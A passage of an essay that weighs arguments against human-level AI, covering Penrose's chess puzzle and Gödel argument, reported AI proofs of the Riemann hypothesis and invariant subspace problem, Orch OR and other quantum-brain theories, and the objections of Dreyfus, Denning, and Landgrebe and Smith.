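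The institute's leader, James Tagg, said that the puzzle needed far too many calculations for even today's supercomputers. This is true only of a program that looks for the answer in the wrong way. Three bishops can occupy the 32 dark squares in 4,960 different ways. Counting positions in which White has taken some of the bishops, the total is 5,489. As long as the locked pieces stay locked, the white king has at most 64 squares and either side may be next to move, so there are at most

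5,489 × 64 × 2 = 702,592

positions to consider. An ordinary laptop could check them all very quickly. Stockfish's search did not treat the locked pieces separately, and its score mostly reflected how many pieces Black had.

Futility Closet, a website of puzzles and curiosities, quotes Penrose's account of what happened when readers tried the position on their computers. Fritz and Stockfish played correctly and drew, even though their scores indicated a likely win. Some programs set to a low skill level avoided repeating moves, gave away the bishops one after another, and finally let White turn a pawn into a queen. Penrose maintained that even the programs that drew did not understand the position.

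He may be right about that. A person who sees why the position is a draw understands it correctly, while a score of −28 is badly wrong. Evaluating a position is a chess task, so in 2017 people were better than leading engines at one such task. But they couldn't use this advantage to get a better result against a strong engine, and there is no reason to think it came from anything non-computable. Two sentences about bishops and light squares are enough to explain the draw, and a programmer could write a check for positions like it.

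*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* notes that in 2025 many advanced engines still struggled to evaluate some positions that experts find fairly easy, and attributes this to the engines' narrow approach. Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already done better in 2023 by training a group of chess programs to play differently from one another. Together the programs solved twice as many hard puzzles, including Penrose's, as the standard version.

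### The Riemann hypothesis

Research mathematics is a fairer test because Lucas and Penrose located the special human ability there. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems. According to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, the mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that they were "totally inaccessible to computers". In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of them, a question about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

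The most famous of the seven was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself doesn't settle on a value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that everywhere else it is zero, *s* has a real part of exactly ½. This determines how closely certain formulas can estimate the number of primes up to a given size.

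Hardly anyone expected a machine to help prove it so soon. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had tried and failed earlier in the year, although Anthropic reported that the attempt led to a new result on a related question. In October the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that a proof would not come before 2050. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the prize problems by the end of the year.

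On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

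People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the intended one. The communities that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics did so within a day. In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified both the proof and the statement of the hypothesis as correct.

Someone who believes in special human insight could say that Alpöge supplied it. By his own account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". The Hindustan Times reports that Claude supplied key steps, including the length of a long chain of mathematical transformations. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Alpöge acknowledged his limited mastery of some of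 the mathematics. If those parts of the proof involved insight, Claude probably had more of it than he did. But we can't tell from this case whether Claude would have found a good approach alone.

People may also have proved the result without help from AI. Before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with other mathematicians a 900-page draft of a different proof, written without AI. They were still checking it in late November.

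### The invariant subspace problem

A result that Anthropic released on 2 December 2026 involved much less human help. When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays where it is. Mathematicians call this line an invariant subspace because the rotation keeps every point of the line on it. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every linear transformation has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space also has such a subspace that is closed. Physicists use Hilbert spaces of this kind in quantum mechanics.

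Claude proved that the answer is no, in a five-page paper that lists it as the only author. It built an operator with no invariant subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes the method. Claude started with operators on finite-dimensional spaces that send every vector to zero when applied enough times, extended them to larger and larger spaces, and took the limit. It then proved by contradiction that the limit has no invariant subspace.

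An internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and helped improve the wording. Claude had studied a construction from an October result by OpenAI on a more modest problem. It kept the idea of assembling an operator from blocks but connected them differently, linking copies of the same block through small changes.

The history of the problem gives reason to doubt that mathematicians can simply see what is true. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, but withdrew it after a gap came to light a few days later. Per Enflo and Charles Neville each proposed a proof of the same answer in 2023 (Antipov 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*). All four were serious mathematicians, and Enflo had solved a version of the problem for a wider class of spaces decades earlier. Their insight led them to the wrong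 answer, and they could not reliably tell from insight alone that it was wrong.

### What these proofs leave open in the logic

None of this refutes Lucas's logical claim. Lean is based on a formal system and accepts only theorems that the system can prove. Gödel's theorem does not rule out a machine finding a proof of any such theorem, however hard it is for people. If the logic behind Lean is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that cannot be proved in Lean without an extra assumption.

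Mathematicians who trust Lean would say that its Gödel sentence is true. But they trust Lean because its axioms seem reasonable and no one has found a contradiction in them in years of use. A machine can also weigh that kind of evidence and state the same conclusion with the same confidence.

The practical claim is in worse shape. If people had an ability to recognise mathematical truth that no program could match, difficult open problems are where one would expect it to give them an advantage, and machines are now solving problems that defeated them for decades. The mathematician Richard Borcherds, a winner of the Fields Medal, says that AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does, according to Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*

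A defender of Penrose could answer that Claude learned from mathematics that people wrote, and so borrowed insights that only people could have had. This may be partly right. The mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis used many ideas that people had already toyed with. But he thought at first glance that the proof by Alpöge and Claude had "completely different ingredients". Even if those ingredients turn out to be familiar, human mathematicians also learn from earlier ones. Borrowed insight would limit AI only if machines stopped producing new results once they had used up the ideas in their training data, and there is no sign of this yet.

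### Proof without understanding

Even so, many mathematicians say something is missing from these proofs. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify Alpöge's proof, says mathematicians know it is correct but do not know what the proof is. James Maynard says mathematicians had wanted to know *why* the hypothesis was true. Tao said of the recent work that "we’ve learned almost nothing mathematically", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, and compared it to strip-mining.

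The mathematician Eugenia Cheng goes further and doubts whether the AI proof is mathematics at all. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. The comparison is good, but the helicopter does get to the top. Human-level AI requires only that machines can reach the results mathematicians reach, whether or not the human process of reaching them has a value of its own.

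One version of the complaint does concern performance. Mathematicians build theories, invent useful concepts, choose which questions are worth asking, and explain results so that others can use them. Other people can judge all of these tasks. Claude did badly at explaining the Riemann proof. Its account in ordinary language ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it because he thought nobody could read it. People have done better at explaining OpenAI's proof of the weaker result. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says he has condensed that proof's argument to half a page.

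In late 2026, human mathematicians still seem to have an advantage in explaining results, and perhaps in building theories. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that their judgement about which questions matter will become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce. But Gödel's theorem gives no reason to expect this advantage to last, because it is about which statements a consistent system can prove, not how clearly anyone explains a proof or how well they choose a problem. Claude's paper on the invariant subspace problem is five pages long, short enough for a specialist to read in an afternoon.

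## Quantum and other exotic physics in the brain

Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem that human understanding goes beyond what any program can do, but the theorem does not show which physical process would make this possible. Since known physics seems to be computable, he needed new physics and a part of the brain where it could act. Aaronson disagrees with him about nearly all of this, but credits him with being almost the only AI sceptic to propose a physical property that would distinguish brains from every existing computer.

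Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist who had read Penrose's first book on the subject, suggested looking in the microtubules of neurons. Microtubules, which other cells also contain, are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres across that help the cell keep its shape. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. In the mid-1990s Penrose and Hameroff published a theory of how microtubules produce consciousness, which they called "orchestrated objective reduction", or Orch OR.

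### The theory step by step

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A tubulin protein can be in a superposition, a quantum state that combines two of its possible shapes | Standard physics, if the protein is well enough isolated |
| In a living neuron, billions of tubulins share one superposition and compute with it | Conjecture |
| Once the superposition involves enough mass, gravity makes it collapse into one of the alternatives | Conjecture, and a change to quantum mechanics |
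| Neither chance nor any program determines which alternative it is | Conjecture, with no precise law behind it |
| The outcome affects when neurons fire, and each collapse is a moment of conscious experience | Conjecture, though one group has reported that microtubule vibrations influence firing |

In Penrose's theory, a superposition lasts for a time of about

*t* ≈ ħ / *E*,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. *E* is the gravitational self-energy, roughly the energy it would take to pull the two arrangements of mass apart against their mutual gravity. More tubulins mean a larger *E* and a faster collapse. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, explain that Hameroff and Penrose at first set *t* at 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves that repeat 40 times a second. That takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, the number in a few thousand neurons. A superposition a twentieth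 of that size would last half a second.

For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, *E* is about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, a trillionth of the heat energy of a single molecule at body temperature. Gravity could therefore cause the collapse only if almost nothing else disturbed the tubulins first.

Physicists can test outside the brain whether gravity makes quantum states collapse. In 2020 researchers working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported no sign of the faint radiation that the simplest version of the idea predicts. Penrose has said that his own version produces no such radiation, which leaves it untested.

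The claim that matters for AI is that the outcome is non-computable, because a program with random numbers can imitate the chance outcomes of ordinary quantum mechanics. Penrose suggests that the outcome instead depends on mathematical truths built into the geometry of space and time. He has not given a law that specifies which non-computable function the brain would evaluate.

At a symposium in 2016, Penrose used an argument from evolution to defend his claim that human understanding is not algorithmic. He argued that a procedure for finding mathematical truths would not have helped anyone escape a sabre-toothed tiger, so natural selection can't have favoured it. Selection must instead have favoured a general capacity for understanding, which people later applied to mathematics. Aaronson replied that arguments of the form "this could not have evolved" have a poor record in biology. Even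 if Penrose is right about what evolution favoured, an algorithm can also be general. A program that learns can pick up skills its designers never had in mind, so the argument does not show that understanding is non-algorithmic.

### How long a superposition could last

When something bumps into a quantum system and carries away information about where its parts are, the collision destroys the system's superposition. Physicists call this decoherence. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) gives the example of a tiny grain floating in water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit the grain ends the superposition.

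A neuron that was both firing and not firing would need about a million sodium ions to be on both sides of its membrane at once. Tegmark calculated that collisions and electrical forces would end this within 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. For microtubules, he considered a moving kink in the pattern of electric charge that was in two places at once. He estimated how long it would last from the pull of a single nearby ion:

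τ ≈ *a*³ √(*mkT*) / (*K N q*² *s*).

Here *a* is the distance to the ion, *m* is its mass, *T* is the temperature, and *k* and *K* are Boltzmann's and Coulomb's constants. *N* is the number of unit charges *q* in the kink, and *s* is the distance between the kink's two positions. With about a thousand charges and a separation at least as large as the width of the microtubule, the formula gives 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas thoughts take at least a hundredth of a second.

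In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had tested the wrong theory. They said Orch OR involves proteins in two shapes at once, not kinks in two places, and that the atomic nuclei in the two shapes differ in position by only about 10⁻¹⁵ metres. This makes *s* about seven orders of magnitude smaller. They also allowed for the fact that tubulin's positive and negative charges largely cancel, and that the surrounding water weakens electrical forces. Their corrected time is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

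Even the longest of these times is 250 times shorter than 25 milliseconds. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues suppose that a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules and shields them while they compute, then liquefies to let the result out. This raises the estimate to between 10 and 100 milliseconds, but nobody has shown that the gel does this in a living brain.

They also noticed that Tegmark's formula predicts shorter-lived superpositions at lower temperatures, but experiments show the opposite. Their own corrected formula has the same fault, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

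Tegmark also argues more generally that any protected quantum system would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. This seems right, and Hagan and colleagues agree that neurons are unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing. But the argument doesn't rule out a quantum process that finishes before passing on an ordinary result, as happens in quantum computers.

A later version of Orch OR shortens the time a superposition has to last to 10⁻⁷ seconds. By Ma and Wang's figures, the superposition would then have to include about 10¹⁵ tubulins, which is one in every ten thousand in the brain and 50,000 times as many as the earlier version required.

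### Microtubules under anaesthesia

Hameroff's theory predicts that anaesthetic gases cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum processes in microtubules, so a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay the effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this in the neuroscientist Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College. They exposed eight male rats to the anaesthetic isoflurane and timed how long it was until each rat, when turned on its back, failed to get all four paws on the ground within 30 seconds. After several sessions they injected the rats with epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, and continued testing for up to 22 days. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

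Seven of the eight rats took longer to lose consciousness after receiving the drug. The average delay was 69 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Leaving out eight unusual sessions narrows the interval to between 13 and 43 seconds.

Every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so the rats might have become used to the gas. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds, and some of their other estimates suggested no tolerance at all. But four other rats, which never received the drug, took 69 seconds longer towards the end of about ten weeks of sessions than at the beginning. Tolerance can evidently produce a delay this large, though it did so over a longer period. A control group on the same schedule, with dummy injections throughout, would have given a much clearer answer.

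Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study in mice broadly replicated the rat study's result with different microtubule drugs. Wiest, in *Conscious active inference II* (2025), calls the mouse study a dramatic confirmation that such drugs interact with isoflurane. The evidence from people is weaker. Surgical patients who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy had a larger rise in blood pressure at incision and needed more opioids. They did not need significantly more anaesthetic, perhaps because these drugs mostly do not reach the brain.

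Other researchers have looked for quantum effects directly. When they shone light on microtubules in solution, the absorbed energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) reports that the anaesthetic etomidate cut this distance to 5.6 nanometres, and isoflurane to 5.8. Ma and Wang think the energy's movement is hard to explain without quantum effects. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of a single tubulin unit, and Orch OR requires billions of tubulins to act together in a living brain.

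### What a positive result would show

If larger experiments confirm that microtubule drugs delay anaesthesia, this would show that microtubules matter, but not that quantum effects are involved. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the gas might instead act classically, by impairing the transport of materials inside neurons and so weakening the signals between them.

A stronger result would be finding that microtubules in waking animals have long-lasting quantum states that disappear under anaesthesia. That would be good evidence that brains use quantum effects and that these effects are related to consciousness. It would not show whether the quantum states are themselves conscious or just keep neurons working properly, as oxygen does. Ma and Wang conclude that no quantum theory yet explains why such a physical process should come with experience.

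Neither result of timing how quickly rats fall over would be evidence about whether brains do anything non-computable. To investigate that, experimenters would have to record the outcomes of many collapses and find a pattern that ordinary quantum probabilities don't predict. They would also need a well-confirmed law of physics whose consequences no program can compute, because a program can be written to reproduce any finite record.

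### Why a quantum computer would not be enough

Quantum effects in the brain would not necessarily put it beyond the reach of ordinary computers, because an ordinary computer can calculate what a quantum computer does. The state of *n* quantum bits, or qubits, is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, one for each string of *n* zeros and ones. The numbers determine how likely the machine is to produce each string when someone reads the result. Each step changes the list according to a known rule, so an ordinary program can store the list, apply the rules and pick a string at random with the right probabilities.

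The list has eight entries for three qubits and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could run such a program. But this practical obstacle doesn't make any function impossible for a Turing machine to compute, so Penrose needs a collapse that breaks the standard rules.

If the brain were an ordinary quantum computer, it might still be too fast for conventional machines to match. But the problems on which quantum computers have a known advantage, such as factoring very large numbers, are ones people do badly in their heads. Nobody has identified a mental task at which people show this kind of speed.

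The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a quantum theory of the brain that requires no new laws of physics. He suggests that clusters of calcium phosphate protect the nuclear spins of their phosphorus atoms, which could stay entangled (linked in a way that has no classical counterpart) for seconds or longer. When entangled clusters broke up in different neurons, they could make those neurons release neurotransmitters together. The evidence is mixed. Xenon isotopes with nuclear spin are weaker anaesthetics in mice than those without it, as one might expect if nuclear spin affects the brain. But when researchers deepened anaesthesia in mice by lowering their calcium, injecting calcium with nuclear spin reversed the effect no better than injecting calcium without it. Even if Fisher is right, a program could in principle calculate everything his clusters do.

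### Analogue processing and chaos

Another objection, which doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, is that quantities in the brain, such as voltages and the timing of impulses, seem to vary continuously, while a digital computer has to round every number to one of a fixed set of values. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation with slightly rounded numbers and got completely different weather.

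Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, describes a worse problem, which Peter Coveney of University College London studied with Bruce Boghosian and Hongyan Wang. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by a constant, keep only the part after the point, and repeat. When the constant is 2, it is easy to see what goes wrong. Computers store numbers in binary, where doubling moves every digit one place to the left. Starting from 0.1011, which is 11/16, the sequence is

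0.1011 → 0.011 → 0.11 → 0.1 → 0,

and it stays at 0 from then on. A typical real number has endless digits, so the true sequence never settles down, and its long-run average is ½. The computer gets the average wrong as well as the path. More digits don't solve this, because a number with a thousand digits reaches 0 within a thousand steps. With most other constants the output looks plausible but can still contain significant errors.

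Randomness solves the problem in this case. The digits of a typical starting number are as patternless as coin tosses, so a program can add a random digit at the far end after each doubling. The sequence then never dies out, and it has the same statistics as a typical true one. Not every chaotic system has such an easy remedy, but the example shows that a digital machine can reproduce the correct statistics even when plain rounding would not.

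Noise in the brain also limits how much its continuous quantities can matter. The voltage across a neuron's membrane swings by about 100 millivolts when the neuron fires. If noise shifted that voltage at random by a tenth of a millivolt, only about 1,000 levels would be distinguishable, and ten bits would be enough to record which level the voltage was at.

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that some equations for continuous systems have exact solutions that no digital computer can calculate. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) cite this proof in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* and say it is still unknown whether brains compute anything that digital computers cannot. The known examples rely on infinitely fine detail in the starting conditions. Even a little noise would erase that detail, so such a process is unlikely to occur in a warm, wet brain.

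### One brain's path or any good path

Highfield argues that consciousness might depend on the exact dynamics of a living brain. For performance, the question is whether a machine must follow one brain's exact path or only behave as well as some brain would.

A weather model can produce realistic storms, and about the right number of them each winter, even though it can't predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon three months from now. Similarly, if the molecules in a mathematician's brain had been moving slightly differently on the morning she proved a theorem, she might have tried another approach first or found a different proof, but she would have been just as good a mathematician. Human skills have to persist despite this kind of noise, so they can't depend on the brain following one exact path.

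Predicting what a particular person will do next would require far more than matching human performance. Aaronson points out that quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state exactly. If a person's choices depended on the details of such a state, nobody could copy that person well enough to predict every choice. A program could still match the person's average performance by drawing its answers from the same probabilities.

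Experience with AI systems also suggests that rounding is not a serious obstacle. Engineers routinely round the numbers in a trained language model to eight binary digits or fewer to save memory, often with little loss of quality.

### Building the process into a device

If performance depended on exotic physics, engineers might still build the relevant process into a machine, as Chalmers says in reply to Penrose. Similarly, Campero and colleagues say that if performance depended on analogue processing, this would limit digital systems but would not rule out neuromorphic ones, which imitate the physical workings of neurons.

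| What performance depends on | Hardware | Likely effect on cost and date |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue processing | Analogue or neuromorphic chips | Some redesign, perhaps with much lower energy use, since a brain runs on about 20 watts |
| Ordinary quantum computation | Quantum computers | A delay until large, reliable machines exist |
| Computable processes in every tubulin | Conventional computers | Far more expensive brain emulation, with no direct effect on AI that learns from data |
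| Non-computable collapse | A device that does not yet exist | A delay that depends on new discoveries in physics |

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁹ tubulins, so an emulation that tracked each tubulin would have about a hundred million times as many parts as one that tracked only neurons. That difference is about 27 doublings, so if affordable computing power doubled every two years, the tubulin-level emulation would arrive roughly 53 years after the simpler one.

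A device that used non-computable collapse would need little material. The 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in the original version of Orch OR weigh about four billionths of a gram, and researchers already work with microtubules outside cells. Most of the cost would come from shielding the superposition, controlling it and reading the result. If neurons do all this at body temperature, the device might not need the extreme cold that many quantum computers require.

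Engineers could not fully simulate such a device before building it, but they could experiment, just as doctors have used anaesthetic gases for more than 150 years without knowing exactly how they work. The harder problem is that a collapse's non-computable answers would be useless unless they were about something. According to the theory, other proteins in the brain "orchestrate" the microtubules so that each collapse is relevant to what the person is thinking about. Nobody knows how they would do this, so engineers would have to find out or invent another method.

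Before anyone could build such a device, physicists would have to confirm that gravity causes collapse and discover the law that governs the outcomes, and neuroscientists would have to show that neurons use this collapse. This could easily take several decades, which would make forecasts of human-level AI by 2028 or 2029 badly wrong. Chalmers's own prediction would probably still hold, because it allows centuries. Once built, the device could be an add-on that conventional AI uses only for tasks that need it.

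## The claim that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Some critics of AI accept that the brain is a physical system that produces intelligence, but deny that anyone could put what it does into a program. They don't appeal to a soul or to new physics. In the 1960s they argued that nobody could write down the rules people live by. Now that machines learn from examples instead, they argue that no set of examples is good enough.

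### Dreyfus on rules and skill

Early AI programs applied explicit rules to explicit facts. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that this method could not handle ordinary life, and used betting on horses as one example. A bettor usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past results. But sometimes other facts matter more, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. A program can't check every fact that might matter, because it would never finish, but if it leaves most of them out, it will sometimes miss the decisive one. Dreyfus thought that people keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness without listing them.

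He saw a similar problem in language. A word's meaning depends on its context, which consists largely of other words whose meanings also depend on context. A program that needs every meaning fixed in advance therefore faces a circular dependency.

Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could manage rote association and simple formal problems, such as checkers, but would make only limited progress at chess and Go. He said that everyday activities that rely on unstated context, including translation between natural languages, were totally intractable for them. He thought progress on these would need a different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain. He reported that a chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess.

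Dreyfus later explained his doubts about rules with an account of skill that he credited to his brother Stuart. A beginner at chess follows rules about counting pieces and controlling the centre. With experience, the player starts to notice things that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side, and learns to choose goals and judge what matters for achieving them. A grandmaster simply sees the right move. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) found no more reason to think that the grandmaster still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously than to think that a cyclist still uses invisible training wheels. He thought that common sense is mostly skill of this kind, and that it depends on having a human body with human needs and feelings.

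### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that his remark about amateur chess had been a statement of fact, not a prediction. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) asked why anyone should care about the fact if it implied nothing about future programs.

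Papert's more serious complaint was that Dreyfus held machines to a superhuman standard. A betting program that ignores some facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but intelligent people also sometimes do worse than each other. Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as the failure of all methods. For instance, Dreyfus argued that computers take too long to search large lists, as if a program had to read a telephone directory from the first page to find a name.

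Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore every possibility up to twenty moves ahead, which supposedly made checkers different in kind from chess. Papert pointed out that checkers offers about seven legal moves per turn, so looking twenty moves ahead would mean examining 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, lines of play. A computer that examined a million lines a second would need about 2,500 years. Checkers programs were already winning without such an exhaustive search, so the difference between the two games seemed to be one of degree.

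Papert turned out to be right about what computers could do. They now translate languages, drive cars, and beat everyone at chess and Go. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) reports that both Dreyfus and the sociologist Harry Collins thought computers would never drive. But Dreyfus was largely right about the limits of rules. Nobody got a machine to translate well or drive safely by writing down all of common sense. Researchers succeeded by training large networks on examples, whereas Papert had dismissed as romantics the people who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines.

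### Dreyfus on machines that learn

By 1992 Dreyfus had noticed that his main objection did not apply to neural networks, because they adjust their connections to fit examples, so nobody has to state any rules. However, he raised new objections to them.

One objection to neural networks was that they may generalise in ways no person would. Dreyfus retells a story, which may never have happened, about an army project to recognise tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well, but someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so it had learned to detect shadows. Another objection was that the world changes. When oil prices soared in 1973, for example, even the experts training a network might not have known which answers were now correct.

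Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, impressed Dreyfus more. One program had played hundreds of thousands of games of backgammon against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. But a programmer has to supply the score, and life outside games has no simple one. People judge how they are doing by their needs and emotions. Dreyfus concluded that a machine would have to share enough human concerns and structure to generalise as people do, and thought it very unlikely that anyone could build such a machine.

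He did not claim to have proved this, and language models have since made it much less plausible. They have no bodies, but they learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who do, and that writing is full of evidence about what people find relevant. If a current model is told that the favourite is allergic to goldenrod and that the fields beside the track are in bloom, it can explain why this might matter to a bettor, even though nobody wrote a rule about goldenrod. Engineers have also partly addressed the problem of the missing score by training models on people's judgements about which of two replies is better.

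Networks still rely on accidental cues, as in the tank story, and they still have trouble when the world changes after training. These are weaknesses in performance, and people share them to some degree.

### Denning on tacit knowledge

The computer scientist Peter Denning has revived the objection for the age of language models. Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, blames Alan Turing for the belief that intelligence can exist without a body. His case rests on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. According to the publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he finds it in common sense, everyday interactions, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. The argument is roughly:

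1. A computer can use only what has a physical encoding that it can process.
2. People cannot encode their tacit knowledge, because they cannot say what it is.
3. So computers cannot acquire tacit knowledge.
4. Human-level intelligence requires tacit knowledge, so computers cannot reach it.

Denning's best evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to catalogue common sense as a list of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, but Denning says they still did not give a program enough common sense to be an expert.

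Cyc supports line 2, but line 3 does not follow. People can record the results of their tacit knowledge even when they cannot describe the knowledge itself. Few people can explain how they tell two similar faces apart, yet neural networks learn to do it from labelled photographs. Denning gives the example of a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a pupil how to play beautifully. Microphones can record the sound and sensors the movement of the bow, and a machine could learn from both, much as the pupil learns by listening and watching.

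Denning even expects neural networks to develop their own tacit knowledge, which people will not be able to understand. He thereby concedes most of what his opponents need, because a machine that can tell a sarcastic remark from a sincere one has the relevant ability, whether or not it uses the knowledge a person would use.

The argument is stronger for skills that leave few records. A video does not show how hard a violinist's fingers press on the strings, and the internet contains far less information about touch and balance than about words. This may well delay robots, but engineers can add sensors or let robots practise. Human-level AI as defined here also covers cognitive tasks, few of which depend on touch. Denning further argues that a robot cannot grasp how the musician feels, but this would affect the performance only if listeners could hear the difference.

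### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The most ambitious version of the claim comes from Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who think that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They defended this in a 2022 book, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, answer its critics. They describe themselves as strict materialists and reject any appeal to the non-physical. Nor do they say that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew the equations that govern it. They say that nobody can ever get the equations, or anything good enough to replace them:

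1. A computer can only carry out a mathematical model, whether a programmer wrote the model or training produced it.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a human organism living in a natural and social environment.
3. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so data about their past do not represent their future.
4. So nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence.
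5. So no machine will ever have human-level intelligence.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. The parts of a complex system affect one another, energy constantly flows through it, and its behaviour depends on context. It can also evolve, so no fixed list covers all its possible states. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and most of the rest of nature as complex.

### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity *X*, if the average of *X* over a long stretch of one history equals its average across all possible histories:

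lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*].

Dice are a simple case. Ten thousand throws of one die and one throw each of ten thousand dice will both average about 3.5.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Across many players, wealth grows on average by a factor of

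½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

per round, a gain of 5%. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, which works out per round at

√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5%. Suppose that everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds. The average across all possible outcomes is about $13,150, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has 52 cents left. Only about one player in seven comes out ahead, and after 1,000 rounds it is roughly one in 7,000. A few enormous fortunes produce the high average.

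Anyone who used the average across players to predict what would happen to one of them would be badly wrong. Landgrebe and Smith see the same danger in machine learning. Training looks for a model *f* with a small average error on *n* examples,

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where ℓ measures how far the model's answer to *xᵢ* is from the right answer *yᵢ*. Statistical theory can guarantee that the error will also be small on new cases, as long as they come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because new situations keep arising that no past data could have included.

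The gamble doesn't support this conclusion. It is non-ergodic, but a program of a few lines can simulate it exactly, and someone who watched a few hundred rounds could work out the odds, because the coin never changes. The logarithm of a player's wealth even behaves ergodically, in that its average growth per round is the same over time as across players. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and that real complex systems lack its regularity. In that case, non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model. Their argument also depends on the claim that the patterns in human life change so much that what people or machines learn from them is soon of little use.

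Some patterns do change like this, as the price of oil did in 1973, but many others hardly change. People still misunderstand sarcasm, dropped glasses still break, and the rules of arithmetic stay the same, so a new situation is usually a new combination of familiar things.

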